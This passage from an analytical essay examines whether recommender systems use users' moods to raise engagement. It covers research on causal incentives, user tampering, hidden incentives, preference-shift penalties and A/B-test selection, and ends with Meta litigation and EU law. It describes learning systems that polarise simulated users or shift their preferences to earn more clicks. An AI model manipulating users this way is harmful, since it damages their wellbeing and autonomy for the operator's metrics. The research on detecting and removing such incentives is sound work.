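A trial with swapped feeds could show that the user's own feed kept her mood low, but not why the app picked the sad videos. It may have picked them because they kept her mood low and people in a low mood scroll longer, or only because she was likely to watch them that night. To find out, an investigator has to determine whether the system could gain from changing her mood, then check whether its choices depend on that gain.

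### A path from content through mood to reward

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, analyse what a system could gain with a drawing known as a causal influence diagram. It has a node for the system's decision, nodes for the rewards that training tries to increase, and nodes for other things that matter, such as the user's mood. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. If an app's reward is viewing time over two days, its diagram contains these arrows:

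- video shown today → minutes watched today
- video shown today → mood tomorrow → minutes watched tomorrow

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if being able to influence that variable separately from everything else its decision affects would change its reward. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision, through the variable, to a reward. The second line above is such a path, so the app may have an incentive to control the user's mood. A myopic system gets no reward for tomorrow's minutes, so its path through mood never reaches a reward and it has no such incentive, however strongly the videos affect her.

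Everitt and colleagues apply this to a feed designed to get clicks, in which posts affect users' opinions and those opinions affect what users click. They mention that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so a recommender might get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

Mood belongs in the diagram even if the software has no variable for it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) illustrates why with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. The system's records of them are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A diagram of the records alone would leave out part of what determines the next click.

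A diagram is more useful for ruling out an incentive than for establishing one. It contains no numbers, so it can't show whether the gain from changing a user's mood is large or trivial. Its arrows are also assumptions that need evidence. The arrow from video to mood assumes that videos affect mood, and the arrow from mood to viewing time assumes that mood affects how long people watch. If people in a low mood watch as much as others, the app has nothing to gain by keeping them low.

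### Two days of viewing

Suppose an app can fill a user's feed today with either sad or cheerful videos. In this invented example, she would watch sad videos for 38 minutes today or cheerful ones for 42. Tomorrow, she will watch for 60 minutes if she is in a low mood and 40 if she isn't. The chance that she is in a low mood tomorrow is 0.5 after sad videos and 0.1 after cheerful ones. Her expected viewing tomorrow is therefore 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 minutes after sad videos, and 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42 minutes after cheerful ones.

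| Content today | Minutes today | Chance of low mood tomorrow | Expected minutes tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 38 | 0.5 | 50 | 88 |
| Cheerful | 42 | 0.1 | 42 | 84 |
| Sad, without the effect on mood | 38 | 0.1 | 42 | 80 |
| Cheerful, without the effect on mood | 42 | 0.1 | 42 | 84 |

A myopic system picks the cheerful content, because 42 is more than 38. A system that maximises the two-day total picks the sad content, because 88 is more than 84. If the chance of low mood is fixed at 0.1 whatever the app shows, the system that maximises the two-day total also picks the cheerful content, because 84 is more than 80.

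The example contains two signatures of instrumental use:

- The system gives up immediate engagement for the sake of a later state. Here it loses 4 minutes today and gains 8 tomorrow.
- Its policy, meaning its rule for choosing content, changes if the content no longer affects mood.

The 8 minutes are also the size of the incentive as Everitt and colleagues define it. If the user watched the sad videos today but tomorrow had the mood that cheerful videos would have produced, the total would fall from 88 to 80 minutes.

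A platform could make this trade, and get the same totals, by adding a forecast of the next day's viewing minutes to an ordinary ranking formula. But a forecast based on past records may overstate how much viewing sad videos cause. People who are already low see more sad videos and watch more the next day, so the formula could favour sad videos even if they don't increase later viewing.

### Why both signatures are needed

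A system might give up engagement today for reasons unrelated to mood. Suppose the divorce monologue is the first part of a series. It yields 38 minutes today and adds 8 minutes tomorrow, when the user returns for the second part, but it leaves her mood unchanged. The totals are again 88 and 84. An app might also show a video with low predicted engagement to test whether she likes that kind of video. In both cases, the system would make the same choice even if videos had no effect on mood.

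The second signature separates these cases from instrumental use, but it is much harder to test. Kasirzadeh and Evans define it for users' preferences in general. By their definition, a system exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from what the same learning process would have produced in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. The comparison is with a system that learned in that world, because a system that had already finished learning may keep its old rule there even though its recommendations no longer affect preferences.

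Kenton and colleagues use a similar idea in their work on discovering agents. In a paper on manipulation by AI systems, Carroll and colleagues summarise that work as defining an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. Kenton and colleagues provide algorithms that alter parts of a causal model and check whether the system's behaviour changes as one would expect if it were maximising a reward. In the app's case, suppose low mood starts to shorten people's viewing. If the app stops favouring sad videos after retraining, its earlier choices probably depended on the effect low mood used to have on viewing.

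Both signatures can also appear in a system that makes people happier. Suppose sad content gets 42 minutes of viewing today and cheerful content gets 38, but people in a low mood watch only 20 minutes tomorrow. The two-day totals are 72 minutes for sad content and 76 for cheerful content. The system gives up 4 minutes today to keep the user cheerful, and it would stop doing so if the videos didn't affect her mood. This is also instrumental use of her mood, although few users would object to it.

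### Having an incentive and acting on it

A system can have an incentive and never act on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive "revealed" if the system would learn the rewarded behaviour, given enough capacity and training, and "hidden" if it would not. For example, a feed might have an incentive to drive away users whose tastes are hard to predict, but a myopic system wouldn't learn to do so, because its training doesn't account for who leaves.

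A system may also have an incentive that is too weak to change its choice. In the two-day example, low mood adds 20 minutes of viewing tomorrow, and sad content reduces today's viewing by 4 minutes. Sad content therefore increases total viewing only if it raises the chance of low mood by more than 4 / 20 = 0.2. If it raised the chance from 0.1 to 0.25, the totals would be 83 minutes for sad content and 84 for cheerful content, and the system would choose the cheerful videos. It would also choose them in the original example if the company valued a minute of viewing tomorrow less than half as much as a minute today.

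Whether the system exploits a feed's influence on mood therefore depends partly on how large that influence is. If ordinary videos change people's moods only slightly, the system gains little by choosing them for that effect, and it will do so only when two videos are almost equally good at holding attention today.

### Reinforcement without instrumental use

Now suppose this user has had a bad week, so she would watch sad videos for 42 minutes today, against 38 for the alternative. A myopic system picks the sad videos, and, as before, her chance of being low tomorrow is then 0.5 instead of 0.1. If she is low, she will again be more likely to watch sad videos, so the system will pick them again. The feed reinforces her low mood, but the system would make the same choice if the videos had no effect on mood, because they bring the most watch time today and its reward doesn't depend on how she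 feels tomorrow.

A system that maximizes viewing over two days would also pick the sad videos, by 92 minutes to 80. It would still pick them if they had no effect on mood, by 84 minutes to 80. Its choice for this user therefore shows neither signature, even though the same system would give up some viewing today to keep another user's mood low.

If someone keeps replaying a divorce monologue, her feed is a poor test of whether the system uses her mood to increase her viewing, because a system that predicts only her next view would show her the same videos. Testing only users like her, who seem most at risk, could therefore miss a system that does choose content for its effect on mood. It is more informative to test people who would rather watch comedy tonight but would watch more tomorrow if they were sad. If the app shows them sad videos anyway, that is some evidence that it is choosing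 videos for their effect on mood.

The distinction may make no practical difference to the user with the bad week, because both systems leave her with the same feed and the same chance of a low mood. It matters to people who think manipulation requires instrumental use, and to engineers who want to fix the problem, since shortening the system's horizon would not help her.

### Experiments with simulated users

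Researchers have tested whether learning systems find and use such incentives, but mostly in simulations and with preferences or opinions instead of moods.

Krueger and colleagues began with a simple game in which a program either cooperates or defects in each round. Defecting earns an extra half point now but reduces the next round's score by a full point. A myopic learner should therefore always defect, while a learner that looks ahead should cooperate. The ratio is the same as in the two-day example, where the system gives up 4 minutes today to gain 8 tomorrow.

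Their basic learners gave no weight to future rewards and almost always defected, as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each still learned only from its immediate reward. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better when the outer loop compared them, so it was more likely to copy them.

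This happened even when the outer loop compared the learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so it starts the current round in a better position. Q-learning, another standard method, which estimates the value of each action from experience, could produce the same result without an outer loop. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time even though it was set to ignore future rewards, so setting a system to be myopic evidently doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way.

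They also simulated a news recommender in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interested them. Adding the outer loop made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but also made users' interests change faster and further. When recommenders with and without the outer loop were equally accurate, the outer loop increased these changes only if they were right more than 60% of the time.

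Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a system that was meant to look ahead, using Q-learning to recommend 30 political posts, one at a time, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. One simulated user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or a right-wing one. They assumed, based on studies of polarisation, that showing people posts from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on posts from their own.

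With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked, the next quarter showing them mostly right-wing posts, and the rest showing them mostly left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. For the user described above, each right-wing post shown in place of a left-wing one reduced expected clicks by 0.3, given her starting preferences, which is the first signature. The system showed centrists, whom it couldn't polarise, what they already preferred. This is close to the second signature, because the unusual recommendations disappeared when the system couldn't polarise the users.

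A crude alternative that didn't exploit polarisation earned about as many clicks, so the system could have done well without polarising anyone. But it kept learning to polarise users when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to predict and prevent the changes that recommenders cause in users' preferences. They compared a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward over time. The simulated users' preferences could drift, and users with preferences in one region chose more predictably, which made high engagement easier to achieve.

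The researchers also trained a system with a penalty for changing users' preferences. They rewarded it for engagement and for choosing items that users would have valued under their initial preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The table gives average scores, in arbitrary units, when the researchers knew the simulated users' true preferences.

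| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under preferences from a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% over the myopic system, from 5.71 to 7.49, but the items users ended up choosing had almost no value by their initial preferences. The myopic system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty largely prevented the shift. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% lower than without the penalty and lower than under the myopic system. A company that competes for viewing time might not consider this loss small.

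A real company wouldn't know its users' true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The systems ranked in the same order under the inferred preferences as under the true ones, but the damage looked smaller. For reinforcement learning without a penalty, the estimate under initial preferences was 1.28, while the true figure was −0.08. A company relying on the model could therefore correctly identify the worse system but underestimate how bad it was.

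### Why simulations do not settle the matter

In each of these studies, the researchers built in the effect that the system could exploit. Krueger and colleagues state that the changes in users occur "by construction", and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule that made people more partisan. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary learning methods can find and use such an effect, but not that sad videos affect real users in this way, or that the effect is large enough to be worth using.

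The simulations were also small. Kasirzadeh and Evans used three news sources and trained on five users, and Carroll and colleagues limited their recommenders to six mixes of content. A real platform has millions of videos, and its users' moods also depend on sleep, work and the weather.

Whether such noise hides an effect of mood from a real system depends on the size of the effect. Suppose two-day viewing has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. By the formula used earlier for the size of a trial, a platform could detect a 4-minute advantage with about 3,600 people in each group, which a popular app could assemble within minutes. To detect an advantage of 0.04 minutes, it would need 36 million in each group. A large platform may therefore be able to learn from effects too small for any academic trial to detect, though some are too small even for a platform.

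A simulation based on real records could be more realistic, and Carroll and colleagues designed their method with this in mind. But the model of the user has to predict correctly what would happen under a different feed. As in Worlds A and B, records from a feed that always matches her mood can't show that. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders would reduce this problem. For mood, the platform would also need regular reports of how people felt.

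### Removing the incentive

An engineer could design the system's reward so that changing a user's mood doesn't increase it. In their example of a feed rewarded for clicks, Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the clicks that a separate model predicts, instead of the clicks that occur. If that model describes the user as she was before she saw any of the recommendations, the system gets no extra reward for changing her. To keep the effects of earlier posts out of the model, they suggest training it to predict how each post would do if it were offered by itself. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model can become outdated. Someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would keep getting recommendations based on her old interests.

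Farquhar, Carey and Everitt propose a more general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They call something "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective counts all the effects of a choice on the reward except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate it, one assumes the delicate part is as it would have been after some default choice.

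In the original two-day example, if the default is cheerful content, the chance of low mood is 0.1 for both options, and the totals are 80 for sad content and 84 for cheerful. If the default is sad content, the chance is 0.5 for both, and the totals are 88 for sad content and 92 for cheerful. The system picks the cheerful videos in both cases. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained on such an objective has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate part.

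A path-specific system may still affect the delicate part, here the user's mood, as a side effect. If sad content would keep the user watching for 42 minutes today and other content for 38, the system picks the sad content, because it ignores what happens to mood. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method is safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended influences are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people meet influences from many directions and can think critically about them. A low mood during a bad week may be less stable, particularly if the videos that hold someone's attention also keep her mood low. The method would then prevent the system from using her low mood as a means to more viewing, but the videos it picks could still reinforce that mood.

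The calculation is also difficult with real people. It requires an estimate of how long the user would watch tomorrow if she had seen sad videos but had the mood that cheerful ones would have produced. No experiment can put her in both situations. The answer is easy to work out in the example because content affects tomorrow's viewing only through mood. But if the sad video is also the first part of a series, an engineer has to separate her wish to see the second part from the effect of her mood. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone can't identify such path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how the effects work.

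### Selection through A/B testing

In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of its product to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the version that does better on some measure. Platforms run these tests repeatedly and retrain their models on new data. Repeated testing and retraining could favour content that keeps people in a low mood, even if no model in the system predicts, represents or optimises for mood.

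Suppose an app ranks videos only by how much it predicts people will watch today, and its engineers test a small change to how it groups videos by sound. Version A leads to mostly cheerful feeds and version B to mostly sad ones. As in the original two-day example, version A is ahead by 42 minutes to 38 after one day, but version B is ahead by 88 to 84 after two. If the test lasts two days, the company launches version B. The engineers may believe that the change made the app better at classifying music. The model still forecasts only what people will watch today, so examining it would not reveal that the test selected for viewing over two days.

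In causal terms, the relevant decision is the choice between versions, and its reward is the measure the company uses to compare them. A diagram of the ranking model alone would show no path through mood to a reward, but a diagram of the whole process would. Similarly, the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments made learners act as if they looked ahead, although each one learned only from its immediate reward. Carroll and colleagues (2023) mention the same possibility for ordinary recommenders, where training, retraining and tuning might together favour long-term manipulative strategies.

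It is unclear how strong this selection is in practice. Many changes to an app have no effect on mood, and a change that lowers mood may fail its test for other reasons. But small effects could add up. Suppose a platform tests 100 changes, of which 50 each raise the share of users in a low mood by 0.2 percentage points and 50 each lower it by the same amount. If mood had no bearing on the results, the launched changes would roughly cancel out. If low mood increases viewing, the platform might launch 35 of the changes that raise the share and 15 of those that lower it. The share of users in a low mood would then rise by (35 − 15) × 0.2 = 4 percentage points.

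A single test would probably not reveal this. If 20% of users are in a low mood, detecting a rise to 20.2% takes mood reports from about 640,000 people in each group, while detecting the combined rise to 24% takes only about 1,700. A platform could therefore keep a randomly chosen group of users on an old version of the app for a year or more and compare their moods with everyone else's.

Such a comparison would show that the accumulated changes influenced mood, but not that the platform selected them for that effect. To show selection, an investigator would need the results of the company's past tests, including tests of changes it rejected. She could check whether the launched changes lowered mood more than the rejected ones. She could then estimate how much of each change's gain in viewing came through mood, subtract that part, and see which launched changes would no longer have passed.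 This applies the second signature to the company's testing process instead of to a model.

Krueger and colleagues tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that a learner doesn't receive the later rewards its own actions produce. For an app, this would mean reassigning users to version A or B at random each day. On the second day, half of each version's users would have seen sad videos the day before and half cheerful ones, so both versions would average 46 minutes. Version A would then have the higher two-day total, 88 minutes to 84. The method worked well in their simple games but not in their simulated news recommender. It would also remove the reward for good long-term effects, such as leaving people satisfied enough to come back.

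Companies have reasons to measure results over longer periods. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2023 that YouTube, Meta and others seemed to be considering long-term measures and more powerful reinforcement learning, originally in part to reduce clickbait. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had already begun to use reinforcement learning. A longer horizon can discourage videos that disappoint people as soon as they open them, but it also allows a system to improve its results by changing people's later moods, which a myopic system has no incentive to do.

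Whether this kind of selection counts as instrumental use depends on what "the system" includes. The ranking model alone does not use anyone's mood as a means to an end. But if the system also includes the tests used to choose which model to keep, then the sad videos may be in the feed partly because they keep people low. That would satisfy Pepp and colleagues' condition that an influence helps explain why a feature occurs.

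### What access each test needs

| Test | What the investigator needs | What could mislead her |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing the diagram | The measures that the company rewards, and over what period; evidence that content affects mood and mood affects viewing | Leaving out A/B tests or other selection outside the model |
| Looking for engagement given up today | Predicted viewing for the videos the app passed over as well as those it showed | Series, trials of new videos, rules for variety |
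| Retraining without the effect on mood | Training code and data, computing power, regular mood reports | Chance differences between training runs; other causes of both mood and viewing |
| Examining past A/B tests | Results for launched and rejected changes, with mood reports | Too few mood reports; missing records of rejected changes |

Outsiders can sometimes do the first of these from published code and documents. The second requires the platform's logs, because a user's screen doesn't show what the app would have predicted for other videos. Even with the logs, the investigator must be able to separate the prediction for today from any terms in the formula that reward later visits.

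For the third test, an engineer could reweight the training data so that low mood is equally common after sad and cheerful content. In the two-day example, half the people who saw sad videos are in a low mood the next day. If she gives those people a weight of 0.2 each and the others 1.8, low-mood users make up 10% of the weighted group, and the group's average viewing that day falls from 50 minutes to 42. She would then retrain the system and check whether it still picks sad content for people who would watch more comedy today.

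This works only if mood itself explains the difference in viewing. If the people who are low the next day have also just lost their jobs and have more time to watch, the reweighting would remove the effect of free time as well. She would also have to retrain the system several times with and without the weights, because two training runs on the same data can produce different feeds. If sad content goes to between 28% and 32% of the comedy-lovers in five runs without the weights, and to between 9% and 12% in five runs with them, the gap is much larger than the chance variation between runs.

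Bots can't replace this test. A researcher could program accounts to watch for longer on the day after a sad feed, but a few dozen accounts would hardly change a policy the app learned from millions of people. The bots might change their own feeds, which would show how the app responds to their behaviour but not why it learned to respond that way.

Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out that platforms rarely give outside researchers the access they need, partly because a clear finding of manipulation would harm the company's reputation. When Twitter published parts of its recommendation code, it withheld the learned parameters of its prediction models, which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important part for such an audit. But even those parameters wouldn't be enough to detect selection through A/B testing, because they don't include the versions that the company tried and rejected.

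## What the operator knew and intended

Outside researchers can rarely see inside a ranking system, but lawyers who sue a company can obtain its emails, research and launch decisions. These records can show what people at the company believed about the feed's effect on users' moods and what they did about it, but they don't measure the effect itself.

Suppose an engineer builds a model to predict viewing without considering mood, and a colleague then shows her good evidence that the feed delays users' recovery from bad weeks. If the company changes nothing, the user still sees the divorce monologue first, for the same reason as before. But the company now tolerates an effect that used to be accidental, and if managers come to rely on the extra viewing, they are using that effect.

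Foresight means that people at the company know, or have good reason to believe, that the feed keeps some users in a low mood. Indifference means they know this and give it little weight. Purpose means they design or keep the feed because it has this effect. The table gives an invented example document for each.

| State of mind | Kind of document | Invented example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
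| Foresight | Research report or test result | "Users in a bad week recover a day later with their own feed." | Whether the finding is right, and whether anyone with power over the feed read it |
| Indifference | Launch criteria or minutes of a decision | "The fix works but costs 0.5% of sessions. Not launching." | Whether managers had another good reason |
| Purpose | Goals, or a rule for choosing between versions | "Low users watch 20% longer. Keep the version that keeps them low." | Whether engineers followed the plan, and whether it worked |

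A company's refusal to fix the problem does not by itself show that it wants users in a low mood. The company may only be indifferent if the fix would reduce sessions by making the app worse at predicting what people like. But if managers refuse the fix knowing that it would reduce sessions because cheerful people watch less, they are keeping users in a low mood to increase viewing.

### The 2017 document on insecure teenagers

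In 2017, The Australian obtained a 23-page Facebook document that, according to Press Gazette, described how Facebook could work out from posts, pictures and online activity when young people felt "stressed", "anxious", "useless" or a "failure". According to SiliconANGLE's *Report reveals Facebook document that could help advertisers target insecure kids* (2017), Facebook confirmed the document was real, and the document allegedly concerned users as young as 14.

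Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* that the premise of the story was misleading. It said that it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state, and that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also said that the data was anonymous and aggregated and that nobody had used the analysis to target ads, but admitted that the research had not followed its review process. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, later testified about the targeting of teenagers by emotional state. Meta called her claims "divorced from reality", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta allegedly targeted ads at teens based on their emotional state*.

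If the document was accurate, Facebook could detect low moods among young people, at least in aggregate, and somebody there thought advertisers would want to know about them. But people who write for advertisers have a reason to exaggerate, and aggregated data might show only that teenagers as a group feel worst on a certain evening. The document was also about advertising. Timing an advertisement for when someone already feels low would exploit her mood without changing it, and would not be evidence of how the feed ranks posts.

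### Meta's research on vulnerable teenagers

In some of its later research, Meta asked people what they thought Instagram did to them. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted a 2020 slide reporting that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. In a note added when it released some of its research on teenagers, Facebook stated that the results were subjective perceptions and that the method could not evaluate causal claims. That is fair, since a teenager can be wrong about why she feels bad. But a company can foresee harm without having proof of it, and one that hears such complaints from a large share of a vulnerable group has a reason to run a study that could test them.

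In a later study, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year about whether they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, according to *Instagram Shows More 'Eating Disorder Adjacent' Content to Vulnerable Teens*, an October 2025 Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle. The researchers then sampled by hand what those teenagers had seen over three months. "Eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what the 223 who often felt bad saw, against 3.3% for the others. If teenagers in both groups saw the same number of posts on average, the 223, about a fifth of the teenagers, received 43% of this material.

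The researchers wrote that they could not tell which caused which, because teenagers who felt bad might have looked for such posts. Jenny Radesky, a professor of pediatrics who reviewed the study for Reuters, thought it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. She noted that much of what people see comes from the feed, not from searches. That makes profiling more plausible, but a feed can also deliver such posts because a teenager lingers on them. Meta also grouped the teenagers by how they felt after using Instagram, so the figures can't show that a low mood came first.

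Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the study proved the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences, and that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content it showed to teenagers on Instagram. The researchers had also found that Meta's existing screening tools, which look for violations of its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content, so anyone who had read the report could no longer assume that ordinary moderation was dealing with the problem.

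### The deactivation study

In 2020, Meta's scientists also worked with the survey firm Nielsen on an experiment called Project Mercury, according to *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), another Reuters report, published in The National. The details come from *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief from school districts that are suing Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Google. Meta planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month. In pilot tests, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then stopped the project.

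Stone said that the method was flawed. Fast Company reports that he mentioned "expectation effects", meaning that people who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better just because they have left. This is a serious problem, since participants know whether they have left Facebook. Independent trials share it, including those behind two pooled analyses in which symptoms of depression fell by about 0.2 standard deviations. After Babel, a newsletter whose writers argue that social media harms teenagers, cites both analyses. Opinions inside Meta differed. According to the school districts' brief, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive, asked whether the company could really attribute the whole effect to media coverage. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

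A company may have good reasons to stop a flawed study, so Meta's decision to stop this one doesn't by itself show indifference. But Meta could have avoided this flaw by giving consenting volunteers one of two rankings without telling them which, so that both groups had the same expectations. Such a trial would also have tested the effect of the ranking. The pilot, like other deactivation experiments, provides some evidence that the platform affects mood but very little evidence that its ranking does.

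The school districts accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020, senators asked whether Facebook could determine if greater use among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression, and the company answered "No". The pilot makes that answer look less than candid, since by then Meta had experimental results on depression and had chosen not to pursue them. But the pilot alone doesn't plainly contradict the answer, because the brief describes its participants only as "people".

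### What employees wrote about ranking

The school districts' brief also quotes Meta employees on the feed. One described a pattern much like the user's bad week, in which "someone feeling bad sees content that makes them feel bad", engages with it, and then finds Instagram flooded with it. Another wrote that ranking algorithms led users into "negative spirals" that were hard to leave. Meta's own expert witness on algorithms agreed that a feed could plausibly become more and more focused on one topic.

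The school districts blame this partly on the system scoring each post separately rather than as part of a sequence. Ten break-up videos may each be harmless but make a viewer miserable when watched in one evening. A technique called listwise optimisation could reduce the problem by scoring sets of posts together, and the brief quotes a Meta document that mentions its successful use at other companies.

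These remarks are evidence of foresight, at least among the people who wrote them. Their superiors may have known less. In 2017, a data science intern at Facebook estimated how many users were addicted. He asked to discuss the estimate with Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, but Mosseri did not meet with him. But employees did send research on problematic use directly to Mark Zuckerberg.

Employees describe the aim as engagement. One wrote that the core algorithm was "literally just mathematically optimizing for" impressions and sessions. Another thought that optimising for sessions "just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers", which sounds like a side effect. The evidence closest to instrumental use of emotions comes from a former employee, who testified that it was widely understood that ranking increased the sharing of posts that provoked shame, disgust, fear or pride, and that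 this meant more engagement and revenue. If managers kept the ranking for that reason, they were using people's emotions as a means to engagement. But none of these remarks describes a plan to keep anybody in a low mood.

The evidence of indifference is stronger, though Meta disputes it. One witness said it was generally hard to make safety changes that might reduce growth or daily use. A researcher who proposed a chronological feed recalled that colleagues laughed at the idea. According to the brief, engineers could launch a ranking change that worsened a safety measure by up to 0.24% for teenagers, compared with 0.1% for the general population. The higher limit could be innocent, since measurements of a smaller group are noisier and a strict limit would block many harmless changes. If noise does not explain it, Meta was accepting more harm to teenagers than to users in general.

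Lawyers for one side chose all these quotations, and Stone called them "cherry-picked". An internal chat may also record a passing opinion or a joke, whereas a launch threshold affects which changes reach users.

### What the 2026 litigation established

More than two dozen states also sued Meta in the federal court that is hearing the school districts' case. In June 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) recorded that the states' claims of unfair design could rest only on features that alter appearance, features related to restricting time in the app, and Instagram's "multiple accounts" function, which left out feed ranking. Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from much liability for what other people post, imposed this limit.

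The states also claimed that Meta had deceived the public by denying that its platforms were addictive. The judge held that the evidence was strong enough for a jury to reasonably find those denials untrue, and allowed the case to go to trial.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 26 August that Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion in a settlement that ended the trial, subject to the court's approval. The jury therefore gave no verdict on whether Instagram is addictive. Whether ranking lowers mood is a separate question, and the case was never mainly about it. A teenager who can't put her phone down may still be cheerful, and someone who uses the app for only twenty minutes a day may watch videos that keep her low.

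Some of the settlement's terms could nevertheless help answer the question about mood. According to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026), Meta would have to offer teenagers a feed without personalisation and give an independent auditor access to relevant company data, systems, records and staff. The auditor would check that Meta complies, and most of the obligations would last ten years. None of these terms requires Meta to measure how the personalised or unpersonalised feed affects mood.

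A jury may still hear claims about Meta's ranking. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue. The school districts argue that Meta should have warned people about the dangers of its ranking, and they have reserved for appeal the argument that neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment protects ranking algorithms. They can win on failure to warn without proving that Meta wanted anyone to feel low.

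### Purpose, effect and foreseeable risk in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

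"Purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend the manipulation, while "or the effect" suggests that results are enough. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, discussed a draft that contained both phrases. They proposed to look for purpose in how the system behaves. On a test they cite, a system aims at an outcome if:

- it could have acted differently
- it can recognise the outcome when it happens
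- it predicts that its action will lead to the outcome
- it benefits from the outcome

A feed that ranks by watch time can meet all four conditions for getting the user to finish the monologue. It fails the second condition for keeping her gloomy unless some part of the system can detect gloom. A platform's A/B tests might favour gloomy feeds for years without the system meeting this condition.

The European Commission's guidelines are less demanding about intention. They accept that a system may learn manipulative techniques that nobody designed, and the Act's preamble states that a provider needn't intend significant harm. The guidelines don't bind courts, however. An effect on mood is also not enough by itself, since it would have to impair a user's decision, such as whether to keep watching until two in the morning, and the harm would have to be significant.

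Franklin and colleagues objected to this focus on behaviour. A system might change people's preferences now and their behaviour only much later, which would make the connection hard to prove. A slow change in mood would create the same difficulty. The Act separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. That could cover a user for being 14, but probably not for having a bad week.

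The Digital Services Act depends less on the operator's purpose. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including actual or foreseeable serious harm to people's mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems contribute to those risks. A company's research on an effect therefore matters even if it proves nothing about intention, because managers who have read it can hardly call the effect unforeseeable.

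In February 2026, the EU announced preliminary findings that TikTok's addictive design breaches the Digital Services Act (Bernard, 2026, *Researchers Embrace Complexity in Social Media and Teen Mental Health*). These findings are accusations, which TikTok can answer before the Commission decides. Like the American cases, they concern addictive design, which regulators could prove without showing that sad videos keep anyone sad.

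| Legal test | Tracking | Influence | Instrumental use | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Not required | Required, on a decision and not only on mood | Not strictly required, but strong evidence of purpose | Required in the Act's own sense, unless the technique is subliminal or deceptive |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Not required | A foreseeable risk is enough | Not required | Not required |
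| US states' deception claims | Not required | Relevant only if the company denied it | Not required | Not required |

Company A, which ranks only to keep people watching, would be unlikely to breach Article 5(1)(a) on most readings, but it could breach the Digital Services Act if it ignored a foreseeable effect on mood. Company B, which ranks to keep people in a low mood, could breach both.

### What researchers can request under Article 40

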